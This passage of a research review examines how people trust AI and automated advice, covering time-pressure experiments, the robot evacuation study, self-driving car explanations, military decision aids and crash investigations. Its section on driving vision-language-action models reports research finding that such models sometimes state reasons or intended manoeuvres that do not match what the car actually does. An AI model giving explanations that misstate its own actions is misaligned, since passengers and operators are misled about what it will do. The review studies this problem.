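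In the larger of two experiments, 316 people treated aliens for 20 minutes. Some saw no timers, while others saw one for the whole session and another that suggested spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien. The table leaves out a group that received a mixture of the three kinds of help. Over-reliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people matched.

| Help from the AI | Timers | Average score | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
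|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Advice shown at the start | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice shown at the start | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

With timers, people who saw the AI's advice at the start over-relied on it significantly more (p = 0.008), accepting more of its bad advice. Yet their average score hardly fell, while the average for people without AI fell by 15 points out of 100. The AI therefore raised scores by 23 points with a timer, compared with 11 points without a timer.

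Some of that acceptance was probably sensible. The AI offered second-best medicines as often as wrong ones. Participants counted as over-relying if they accepted a medicine when a better one existed, even if they had confirmed that it would work and were hurrying to the next alien.

The other experiment gave weaker results. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and over-reliance on advice shown at the start rose only from 51% without timers to 56% with them, which could be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. That would have made the two kinds of block more alike, so the researchers kept the groups separate in the larger experiment.

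Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before they saw the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on it. Both findings fit a bias called anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they meet and adjust it. Adjusting takes effort, so people stop too early when they are rushed. The first answer was the AI's in the alien task and the person's own in Cao and colleagues' study.

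People who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten as well. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group, Swaroop and colleagues looked at hard puzzles under time pressure. People prone to over-reliance scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way, and were faster when the advice came first. Because the groups were small, these results are more like hypotheses for a later trial than findings.

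Every recommendation in the alien task came with an explanation, so the experiment shows how time pressure changes people's use of explained advice, but not whether the explanations made them more or less likely to accept it. A minute per puzzle is also much longer than drivers usually have to make a decision.

### Following a faulty robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant through a real building to a conference room to fill in a survey. A hidden researcher was steering the robot. For some participants, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the participant sat behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot, now brightly lit, was pointing towards an exit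 at the back of the building. The way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs, was in another direction.

All 26 people in the main test followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, gives a total of 42 volunteers because the team also tested variations. In one, an experimenter told participants that the robot had broken down, and they still followed it. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

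The result may not contradict the idea that visible errors quickly destroy trust, because the robot's earlier errors were in a different task, with nothing at stake, and participants may not have thought them relevant to evacuation. The errors that did make people hesitate occurred during the evacuation itself. The Georgia Tech team also mentions earlier simulation research without a realistic emergency, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The team suspects that urgency made people see the robot as an authority figure.

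The experiment cannot confirm this because it had no comparison group that faced the same choice of exits without an alarm. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. Participants, most of them students, may have realised that they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or believed that they had to follow it to complete the study. Because the robot gave no reasons for its directions, the experiment shows how far people in a hurry may follow unexplained advice, but not whether an explanation would have made them more careful.

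### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

Research on explanations in cars began with true messages. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. About one second before it braked, a voice gave one of three messages. A "how" message stated what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), a "why" message gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third combined the two. A control group heard no message.

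Drivers who heard only the "how" message drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard the combined message drove most safely, with an average of 1.06 such incidents, but it put them in the worst mood. Drivers liked the "why" message best, although on its own it made no difference to their steering. This is another case in which ratings did not match behaviour.

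Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave all the driving to the car, although it controlled only the brakes. The message may also have left them wondering what the car had detected. They think the combined message was too much to take in, and its length supports this explanation. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes less than a second, but "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes nearly three. If the message started one second before the car braked, drivers heard the reason only after braking had begun.

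The findings are tentative because each group had only 16 people. The researchers measured six aspects of safe driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only on running over the edge of the road. However, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, supports the point about length. It reports four experiments, two in a simulator and two in a car on public roads, and concludes that drivers could not process several messages at once when they had to respond quickly.

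### Wrong explanations for faultless driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, reused the distinction between "how" (which they call "what") and "why", but made some of the messages false. They showed 232 people in the United States simulated videos, each 10 to 30 seconds long, from inside a self-driving car. In one, the car slowed for a pedestrian in fog. In others, the car avoided a driver who had run a red light, or the car dealt with a flat tyre. The car explained each action on its dashboard and in a synthetic voice.

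Each participant saw nine scenarios in three versions, making 27 videos in random order. The driving was identical in all three versions of a scenario. Only the explanation changed:

- An accurate explanation gave the right action and the right reason, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- A "why" error gave the right action with a wrong reason, so the car blamed a cyclist when the person crossing was on foot.
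- A combined error got both wrong. The car announced that it was merging right because of a cyclist, when it was in fact slowing for a pedestrian.

The researchers intended the driving to be faultless. When they found small faults in three of the 27 scenarios, such as crossing the centre line in a turn, they removed those scenarios from the analysis.

After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and said whether they would rely on it in that situation or take control themselves.

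| | Accurate explanation | Wrong "why" | Wrong "what" and "why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All the differences between the three versions were significant (p < 0.001), and the versions ranked in much the same order in every scenario. Participants disliked false explanations, as expected, but strikingly they also rated the driving itself as worse (second row), although it had not changed. This resembles the XAI halo effect, in which a bad explanation leads people to distrust good advice. The car's driving counts as the advice here. It was right every time, but false explanations increased the share of people who said they would reject it from 63.5% to 84%.

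Whether the loss of confidence was a mistake depends on how the car works. If separate programs drive the car and write the explanations, passengers can't judge the driving from a false explanation. But if both rely on the same cameras and software, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may later mistake a child for a traffic cone, and a passenger has good reason to worry. Participants could not tell which kind of car they were watching. Kaufman and colleagues suggest showing separate indicators for the driving and the explanations, but acknowledge that this would mislead people if the two are connected.

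Despite this distrust, participants' trust in self-driving cars in general did not change significantly, as measured by four questions they answered before and after the session. They did feel afterward that they understood the cars' decisions less well. Participants who trusted self-driving cars more at the start gave higher ratings throughout.

### Errors about the action and errors about the reason

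Passengers can check what a car says it is doing just by noticing how it moves, but to check why, they have to find the pedestrian or cyclist in the scene. The two kinds of error also have different implications. If the car gives the wrong reason for braking, it has still braked, but if it announces a merge while slowing down, it might be about to merge.

Kaufman and colleagues tested the second point by sorting the false action statements by what would have happened if the car had done as described. Confidence in the driving was 0.45 points lower and satisfaction 0.46 points lower when the described action would have caused a crash than when it would have been harmless. Comfort may also have been lower (by 0.38 points, p = 0.07). People therefore seem to have imagined the consequences of the errors, not just counted them.

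The researchers advise developers to get the "what" right before the "why", but their evidence for that order is thin. A wrong reason alone lowered confidence in the driving by 1.48 points, and adding a wrong action lowered it by a further 0.84. The second drop may be smaller because ratings were already low, or because people had already lost faith in the explanations. The researchers did not test a wrong action with a right reason because they thought that pairing was too implausible. When asked directly, participants rated the accuracy of the "what" and the "why" as almost equally important (3.96 and 3.91 out of 5).

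People were also less comfortable relying on the car in scenarios they considered dangerous, and more willing to rely on it in ones they considered difficult, perhaps because they doubted they could do better. A wrong reason reduced comfort less in the more dangerous scenarios, but more in the more difficult ones. These patterns largely disappeared when both parts of the explanation were wrong, and Kaufman and colleagues find them hard to interpret.

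### What ratings of a video leave open

Kaufman and colleagues' participants watched videos at home and stated what they would do. They did not control a car, faced no risk of injury, and had no deadline for answering. Their average age was 23.6, and about 74% were women. The researchers ruled out a test on real roads as unsafe.

The design probably also made the errors unusually noticeable. Each participant saw the same drive three times with three different explanations, so they could easily work out what the study was about and rate accordingly. A passenger normally hears a single explanation and may not notice that it is wrong. The study also had no version without explanations, so it cannot show whether a false explanation is worse than none or an accurate one is better. The researchers still recommend that carmakers use explanations they are confident in, or possibly none at all.

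The car always drove well, so the study could detect unwarranted distrust but not over-trust. Researchers would need a version with bad driving to find out whether an accurate-sounding explanation stops people from taking control when they should.

### Wrong explanations in a takeover

A false explanation may be most dangerous during a takeover request, when a self-driving car returns control to the driver. Kaufman and colleagues warn that people who have lost trust in a car because of its explanations might take over at the wrong time and cause an accident. A driver who trusts the car too much might instead wait for it to stop by itself if the display reads "Braking" while the car is not braking. In Koo and colleagues' study, drivers performed worst with a similar message, even though it was true.

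In the Delft study, each driver went through nine takeovers, and the request came at an unpredictable moment 30 to 60 seconds into the drive. The researchers varied the traffic and what drivers were doing before the request, but not explanations. An experiment could show how false explanations affect behaviour by adding Kaufman and colleagues' three kinds of message to that procedure, along with a group that received only the request.

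Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would not work in such an experiment, because they require a first answer that a driver with seven seconds has no time to give. A driver may also accept the request too late, so recording only whether they accepted or rejected it would not be enough. Researchers would need to record when the driver braked or steered, which way they steered, and where they looked first. Gaze would help distinguish a driver who ignored the message from one who believed it and searched for a cyclist who was not there. The experiment would also need some requests that the driver could safely ignore, because otherwise a message that made people grab the wheel every time would look like an improvement.

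### Driving models that write their own reasons

The researchers wrote the explanations in Kaufman and colleagues' study, but some newer driving systems write their own. These systems, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, produce text and then output a path for the car. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that first writes a short account of what the car should do and why, then plots the car's path for about the next six seconds. On the road, it took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan. A car at 65 mph travels about 3 metres in that time, and more than 100 metres in the time it takes a person reading four words a second to read a 14-word reason.

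Nvidia trained the model partly by having it imitate written reasons paired with recordings of human driving. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, imitation alone has several weaknesses, two of which affect the explanations a passenger would read. The model may cite causes that are not in the scene, or give a reason that contradicts the car's path. These closely match Kaufman and colleagues' errors about why the car acts and what it does.

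To reduce both, Nvidia added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones. A second AI model compared each reason with a reference answer and graded it from 0 to 5. A set of rules then checked whether the steering and braking matched the stated intention. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, and consistency between reason and action improved by 37%.

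A model can score higher on these tests without giving faithful reasons. The grader gives higher scores to reasons that resemble a good human answer, so it tests plausibility. The consistency check is more useful to a passenger because it discourages false statements about what the car will do. But the written reason and the planned path can match without one causing the other. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) says that the part of Alpamayo that plots the path uses the model's processing of the images and the car's recent motion as well as the written reason. The path can therefore depend directly on the images rather than on the reason.

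Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much a driving model's written reason affects the path it plots. They changed the text a model had written and had the model plot a new path for the same scene. In one test they deleted the reason. In another they replaced the decision in the text with a different one, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They measured how far the path moved, subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, and divided the result by how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table covers three of their four models, all tested on recordings of the same real driving events.

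| Model | Effect of deleting the reason | Effect of changing the decision in it | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

The last column covers scenes in which the unaltered reason announced a move to the left or right. AutoVLA usually went the way it had announced, yet changing the announcement moved its path less than deleting it did. Its text may predict the car's movement well without affecting it much, perhaps because the text and the path both follow from the same images and route instructions. For Alpamayo-1.5, the content of the reason had some influence on the path, but the announced direction predicted where the car would end up no better than chance.

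That last comparison may understate how often the Alpamayo models do what they announce. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on. A car that nudges left around a parked lorry and then returns to its lane has done what it announced, but it may finish on either side of the line it started on, especially if the road bends. Nvidia's own check measures steering along the way, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. The version of Alpamayo-R1 in this test had also not gone through reinforcement learning, but Alpamayo-1.5 had and did no better on this measure.

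The researchers also edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the models were describing what was in the images. But the path did not always match the new reason. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's message changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, while its path stayed about the same. The second message would have misinformed a passenger about what the car was about to do, and this kind of error lowered ratings most in Kaufman and colleagues' study.

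## Experiments with military decision aids

Military decision aids do many of the same jobs as civilian ones, such as recognising what is in an image, ranking options and planning routes. *What is Human in Judgment?* lists uses that include telling friendly from enemy forces, allocating supplies and deciding which casualties need care first. Ukraine's Delta and Kropyva systems combine reports from battlefield sensors and make recommendations, and the US military's Maven system helps identify targets. The operator may see anything from a one-line identification to a map with camera feeds and a proposed route, and usually has to accept or reject the system's suggestion.

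Experiments on aircraft identification have measured how people respond to right and wrong advice, but the advice came without reasons. Experiments on controlling unmanned vehicles varied the reasons given, but these were mostly accurate.

### Friend or enemy in seven or ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using a guide to wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. The last five were harder because the image hid one of these features completely.

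In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". These descriptions did not explain why the adviser had called a particular aircraft friendly or hostile. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right, so an adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than one described as still being tested.

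Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. They switched only about 1.7 percentage points more often when the AI was described as well tested, and this difference appeared mainly among people who already trusted AI more than average. People followed the human adviser more often than the AI when both were described as well tested, but followed the AI more often when both were described as little tested.

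Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much people already knew about AI, and combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index. The estimated rate of switching to the AI's answer was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25% further up the scale and fell to 16% for those with the highest scores. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They suggest that complete beginners avoid AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts come closest to the right amount of reliance.

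A switching rate can't establish this, because the fall from 25% to 16% could mean that experts followed bad advice less often or that they rejected good advice more often. A further analysis gives some support to the researchers' interpretation. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. But that analysis leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it can't show how often people rejected correct advice.

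The participants also did little better than chance at the task. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, and guessing between two options would average 2.5. Most of them therefore had little basis for judging whether the adviser was right, unlike a trained operator.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper measures the two errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check every feature against the guide.

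| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right in untimed practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. The adjusted estimates, which account for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores, are about twice as high as the raw figures because they are shares of the rounds with wrong advice, while the raw figures are shares of all the rounds analysed. If the AI was wrong in half of the rounds analysed, the raw figures become 18.0% for civilians and 7.8% for cadets when expressed as shares of the rounds with wrong advice, almost the same as the adjusted estimates.

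The cadets' advantage is probably real, but its cause is unclear. The researchers suggest military education and training in AI, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, came from one country's academy while the civilians came from nine countries, and were much better at identifying aircraft, which would make them less reliant on advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

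The cadets' trust doesn't explain the difference either. They scored slightly higher than the civilians on a general measure of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet followed wrong advice less often. But they were more sceptical when asked whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. More cadets disagreed than agreed, while civilians tended to agree.

Cadets switched after 8.5% of recommendations from well-tested advisers and 4.6% from little-tested ones. The researchers take this as evidence of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but it could not have made the cadets more accurate here, because both kinds of adviser were right equally often. The label "extensive testing" was therefore misleading about the adviser's reliability, and the cadets responded to it more than the matched civilians did.

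### Whether people rejected right advice more often

In the reported figures, civilians rejected correct advice five times as often as they followed incorrect advice, and for cadets the ratio was more than eleven to one. The researchers conclude that people were generally more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Judging by the numbers of rounds, much of this difference seems to come from how the researchers counted rejections.

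Someone who calls an aircraft friendly and keeps that answer when the AI agrees has not rejected the AI's advice. The researchers say they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which would exclude such cases, but the totals are too large to include only those rounds.

The analysis seems to include all the easy rounds with AI advice, not only those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds, or 1,180 in all. Four of the nine versions of the experiment involved AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have included it, and the study analyses 516. For the civilians, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the study analyses 1,592. Because the AI was right at random half the time, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these rounds, however skilled the participants were.

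If so, the cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds. In practice, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly. At that rate, their initial answers would have been correct in about 199 of those rounds, leaving only 59 in which they could have rejected correct advice. Even if they had been guessing, there would have been only about 129 such rounds, but the study reports 229 rejections. The study therefore probably counted many cadets as rejecting advice when they had kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

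Removing the 199 agreements leaves about 30 real rejections, compared with 20 cases of following wrong advice. This estimate is uncertain because the cadets' accuracy before advice may have been different in the timed rounds than during practice. If it was 85% in the timed rounds, only about 10 real rejections would remain. By the same calculation, civilians would have followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. This is hard to believe, so their practice scores are probably a poor guide to the later rounds.

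Some asymmetry may remain when each type of error is measured against the number of chances to make it. Assuming the cadets' practice accuracy of 77%, they would have rejected right advice in about half of the 59 cases where they could, and followed wrong advice in about 10% of the 199 cases where that was possible. But this asymmetry could arise without any distrust of AI. Anyone who changes their answer in less than half of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will produce an asymmetry in this direction. For example, someone who changed their answer in 20% of disagreements would reject 80% of right advice and follow 20% of wrong advice.

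The comparison with human advisers also shows little sign of an aversion to algorithms in particular. Cadets switched after 6.5% of the AI's recommendations and 6.1% of the analyst's, and civilians after 12.1% and 11.1%. These rates are about half the overall ones in the study's summary tables (14% for cadets and 23% for civilians), which is another sign that the denominators vary. The researchers caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Reanalyzing only the individual rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right would show how often people rejected good advice.

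### Giving operators the agent's reasons

Research on unmanned vehicles addresses explanations more directly, through work on "agent transparency", meaning how much of a system's intentions, reasoning and expectations the operator can see. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, describes a widely used model with three levels. At the first level, the system shows what it is doing or proposes to do. The second level adds its reasons, and the third adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

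In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct several unmanned vehicles on missions such as searching for a boat. For each mission, a software agent proposed a preferred plan and an alternative. The preferred plan was wrong in three of eight missions because the agent had not accounted for outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted. Participants had received that information and could use it to choose the alternative.

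Every participant used three versions of the display. The basic one showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, in text and in a graphic, including factors such as the vehicles' speed and how much ground their sensors could cover. The third also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The table gives the rates from Bhaskara's review and the overall figures calculated from them.

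| Display | Accepted the preferred plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Seeing the aid's reasons made participants better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, an improvement in judgement that many of the civilian trials failed to find. An operator who always accepted the aid's preferred plan would have been right in only 62.5% of missions. Participants did not take longer to decide when they saw more information, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload.

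The task suited explanations unusually well because the agent's mistakes came from information it had overlooked, and its reasons showed which factors it had considered. A participant who knew that the commander wanted something else could notice that the agent's reasons left this out. The explanation probably made checking easier, as the highlighted paths did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes. It would not help an operator in this way if the agent misread a radar image and then confidently described the wrong object.

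### A convoy and an out-of-date report

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested the effect of giving reasons for recommendations in a busier setting for the US Army Research Laboratory. Sixty people recruited through a university guided a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, one robotic ground vehicle and one drone through a city. They watched a map and several camera feeds, looked for hostile people, and answered questions from their commander. An agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes over three missions. Participants should have rejected six of them.

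One group of 20 saw only the message "Change to convoy path recommended". A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the message, the reason and how many hours ago the report had arrived.

| Message | Wrong changes accepted (out of 6) | Right changes rejected (out of 12) | Right decisions (out of 18) | Trust score (12 to 84) | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
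| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 58.6 | 7.6 s |
| With a reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 54.4 | 7.5 s |
| With a reason and the age of the report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 61.6 | 8.1 s |

People accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations when these came without a reason. Adding a reason cut this to about one in five (p = 0.001). Rejections of right recommendations rose slightly, but the increase was well within chance. The improvement in the total number of right decisions was less certain (p = 0.053). Decision time and reported workload did not differ significantly.

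Adding the age of the report undid most of the benefit. Acceptance of wrong recommendations rose again, to 44%, significantly more than with the reason alone. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous. If a report of fog is four hours old, the fog may or may not have cleared, and the participants had no rule for deciding. Some may have accepted the recommendation because they could not interpret the information.

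The group that saw only the reason made the best decisions but gave the agent the lowest trust scores. The group that also saw the report's age gave significantly higher trust scores and accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations as the reason-only group.

These results contrast with the asymmetry reported at West Point. When given no reasons, people accepted 54% of wrong recommendations and rejected only 7% of right ones. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the plans also accepted more of the wrong ones (45%) than they rejected of the right ones (24%). One likely cause of the difference is that the cadets had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived, while the convoy operators saw the agent's recommendation first. The convoy operators also knew nothing about conditions on the alternative route, and the researchers had told them it was at least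 as safe as the original.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about both routes. Giving reasons for the recommendations had little effect on how often people accepted wrong ones, perhaps because the map already showed much of what they needed. The age of the report still seemed to encourage people to accept recommendations too readily. Performance also depended more on individual differences, such as spatial ability.

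### How much to show

Bhaskara reviewed five sets of studies, including these, and found that giving reasons generally improved performance but that adding further information had mixed effects. In one simulation, participants planned routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. They used less fuel when the system explained its route choices, but fuel use rose when it also predicted how much of their resources the mission would use. In another, predictions improved people's understanding of what a robotic squad member was doing, but adding information about the robot's uncertainty did not improve it further.

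Statements of uncertainty don't have a consistent effect. They were the most useful addition in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, where they raised correct rejections from 67% to 81% and increased trust in the agent's decisions. In *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which reports two studies, trust rose as operators saw more of an agent's reasoning but did not rise further when they saw its uncertainty. The lack of a further rise is not necessarily a failure, since a good statement of uncertainty should sometimes make people trust a recommendation less.

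The evidence on workload and response time is more consistent. None of the three studies in Bhaskara's review that measured workload found an increase, and only one of the three that measured response time found that people took longer when they saw more information. However, Bhaskara points out that researchers had not yet tested whether the benefits would hold under time pressure. Wright and colleagues' participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge each message, but the simulation then paused until they had decided, which would not happen in real air defence.

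### False reasons, serving officers and language models

Hardly any of this research tests what happens when a military aid gives a false reason. The aids in the aircraft studies gave no reasons. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the information supporting the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when a recommendation was wrong.

Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment comes closest to testing misleading explanations. The commander sent participants messages about whether there was still activity in an area, and two messages in each mission gave them grounds to override the agent. If the agent cited fog that the commander had just reported gone, both its advice and its reason were wrong. In that case the false reason helped, because participants could use it to work out which report to check. But they had a trustworthy second source on the same screen. The experiment also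 had no group that saw the same wrong advice with a different reason, so it can't show how a more convincing false reason would have affected participants.

Serving officers are mostly missing from these experiments as well. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but their participants were students who were not yet officers. They recommend repeating it with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. Earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow asked members of the US military about their attitudes to AI. Some trusted it in theory but were cautious about how the military should use and supervise it. These answers are weak evidence of how the same people would act when they had to identify an aircraft on a screen.

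Research on language models in military planning has so far focused on the models themselves. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested which actions language models chose in a simulated crisis and how much those actions could harm civilians. The simulation left out random events and uncertain information, and no human operator decided whether to follow the models' suggestions. The study warns against using its harm scores to predict casualties if operators followed such suggestions. To predict casualties, researchers would also need to know how often officers reject a harmful plan, and whether they reject it less often when the model supplies a fluent justification.

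## Accident investigations: cars, air defence and targeting

An accident investigation reconstructs a single event from recordings, wreckage and interviews, while an experiment compares people who saw different displays in the same situation. Investigators can often establish the order of events to within a tenth of a second, and what the operator could see and hear at each moment. They can't tell from one accident how often people use the same system safely, or what the operator would have done with a different display.

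Investigators also find over-trust more easily than distrust. They will examine a lane-keeping system if it steers a car into a barrier while the driver looks away. But if a driver switches the system off out of distrust and then drifts into the barrier, they will probably treat it as an ordinary crash. A long list of accidents involving over-trust is therefore not evidence that over-trust is more common than distrust.

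In most of the cases below, the system displayed its status, such as a route, a mode or a label for an aircraft, without giving reasons, so these cases are evidence about trust in automation and bear only indirectly on misleading explanations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin) describes two forms of automation bias: errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong guidance. The experiments on wrong advice dealt with errors of commission, but most of the car crashes involved errors of omission. Explanations can do little about those, because the system can't explain a problem it hasn't detected.

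Recordings can also correct what people say about a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. But Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the driver had overridden the software by pushing hard on the accelerator.

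### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out a timeline from the car's own data.

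| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What the operator heard |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | Nothing |
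| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path, and an emergency | Nothing |
| 0.2 | The same, with a collision now unavoidable | An alert |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected the woman, roughly 110 metres away. It alerted the operator when she was less than 4 metres away. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road.

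Uber had designed the software to give no alert in the last second, because it expected the operator to notice the hazard unaided. Uber also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so when the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for that second while it checked the hazard. Uber had turned off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, which left the operator as the only safeguard.

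The operator was looking down, towards where she had put her phone, from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. She looked up before the alert sounded, so the alert can't have prompted her to. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from supervising a machine that usually works.

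That diagnosis is plausible, but phone use alone doesn't prove over-trust. A government survey found that 9.7% of US drivers were using a phone at any given moment in daylight in 2018, when few cars could steer themselves. The Uber operator spent 34% of her driving time looking down, far more than most drivers could manage without crashing, which suggests she was relying on the software. But her case alone doesn't show how she would have behaved in an ordinary car.

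The tablet beside the operator showed the route and the car's movement. If it had also faithfully reported what the software had concluded about the road, it would have indicated until 1.5 seconds before impact that nothing was in the car's way. That would have been wrong, and it might have reassured anyone who glanced at it. An operator who saw the label keep changing might instead have become suspicious and looked up. The investigation can't show which would have happened.

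### A Tesla driver who knew about the fault

Five days later, a Tesla hit a concrete barrier's crash cushion in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, was on. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autopilot steered the car out of its lane 5.9 seconds before impact, into the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit. Two seconds later, Autopilot no longer detected a car ahead and began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set.

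The driver received no warning. Autopilot did not alert him that it had left the lane, and Tesla had designed the separate collision-warning system to recognise vehicles, not crash cushions. He did not brake or steer. He had a game open on his phone, but the phone's records could not show whether he was holding it.

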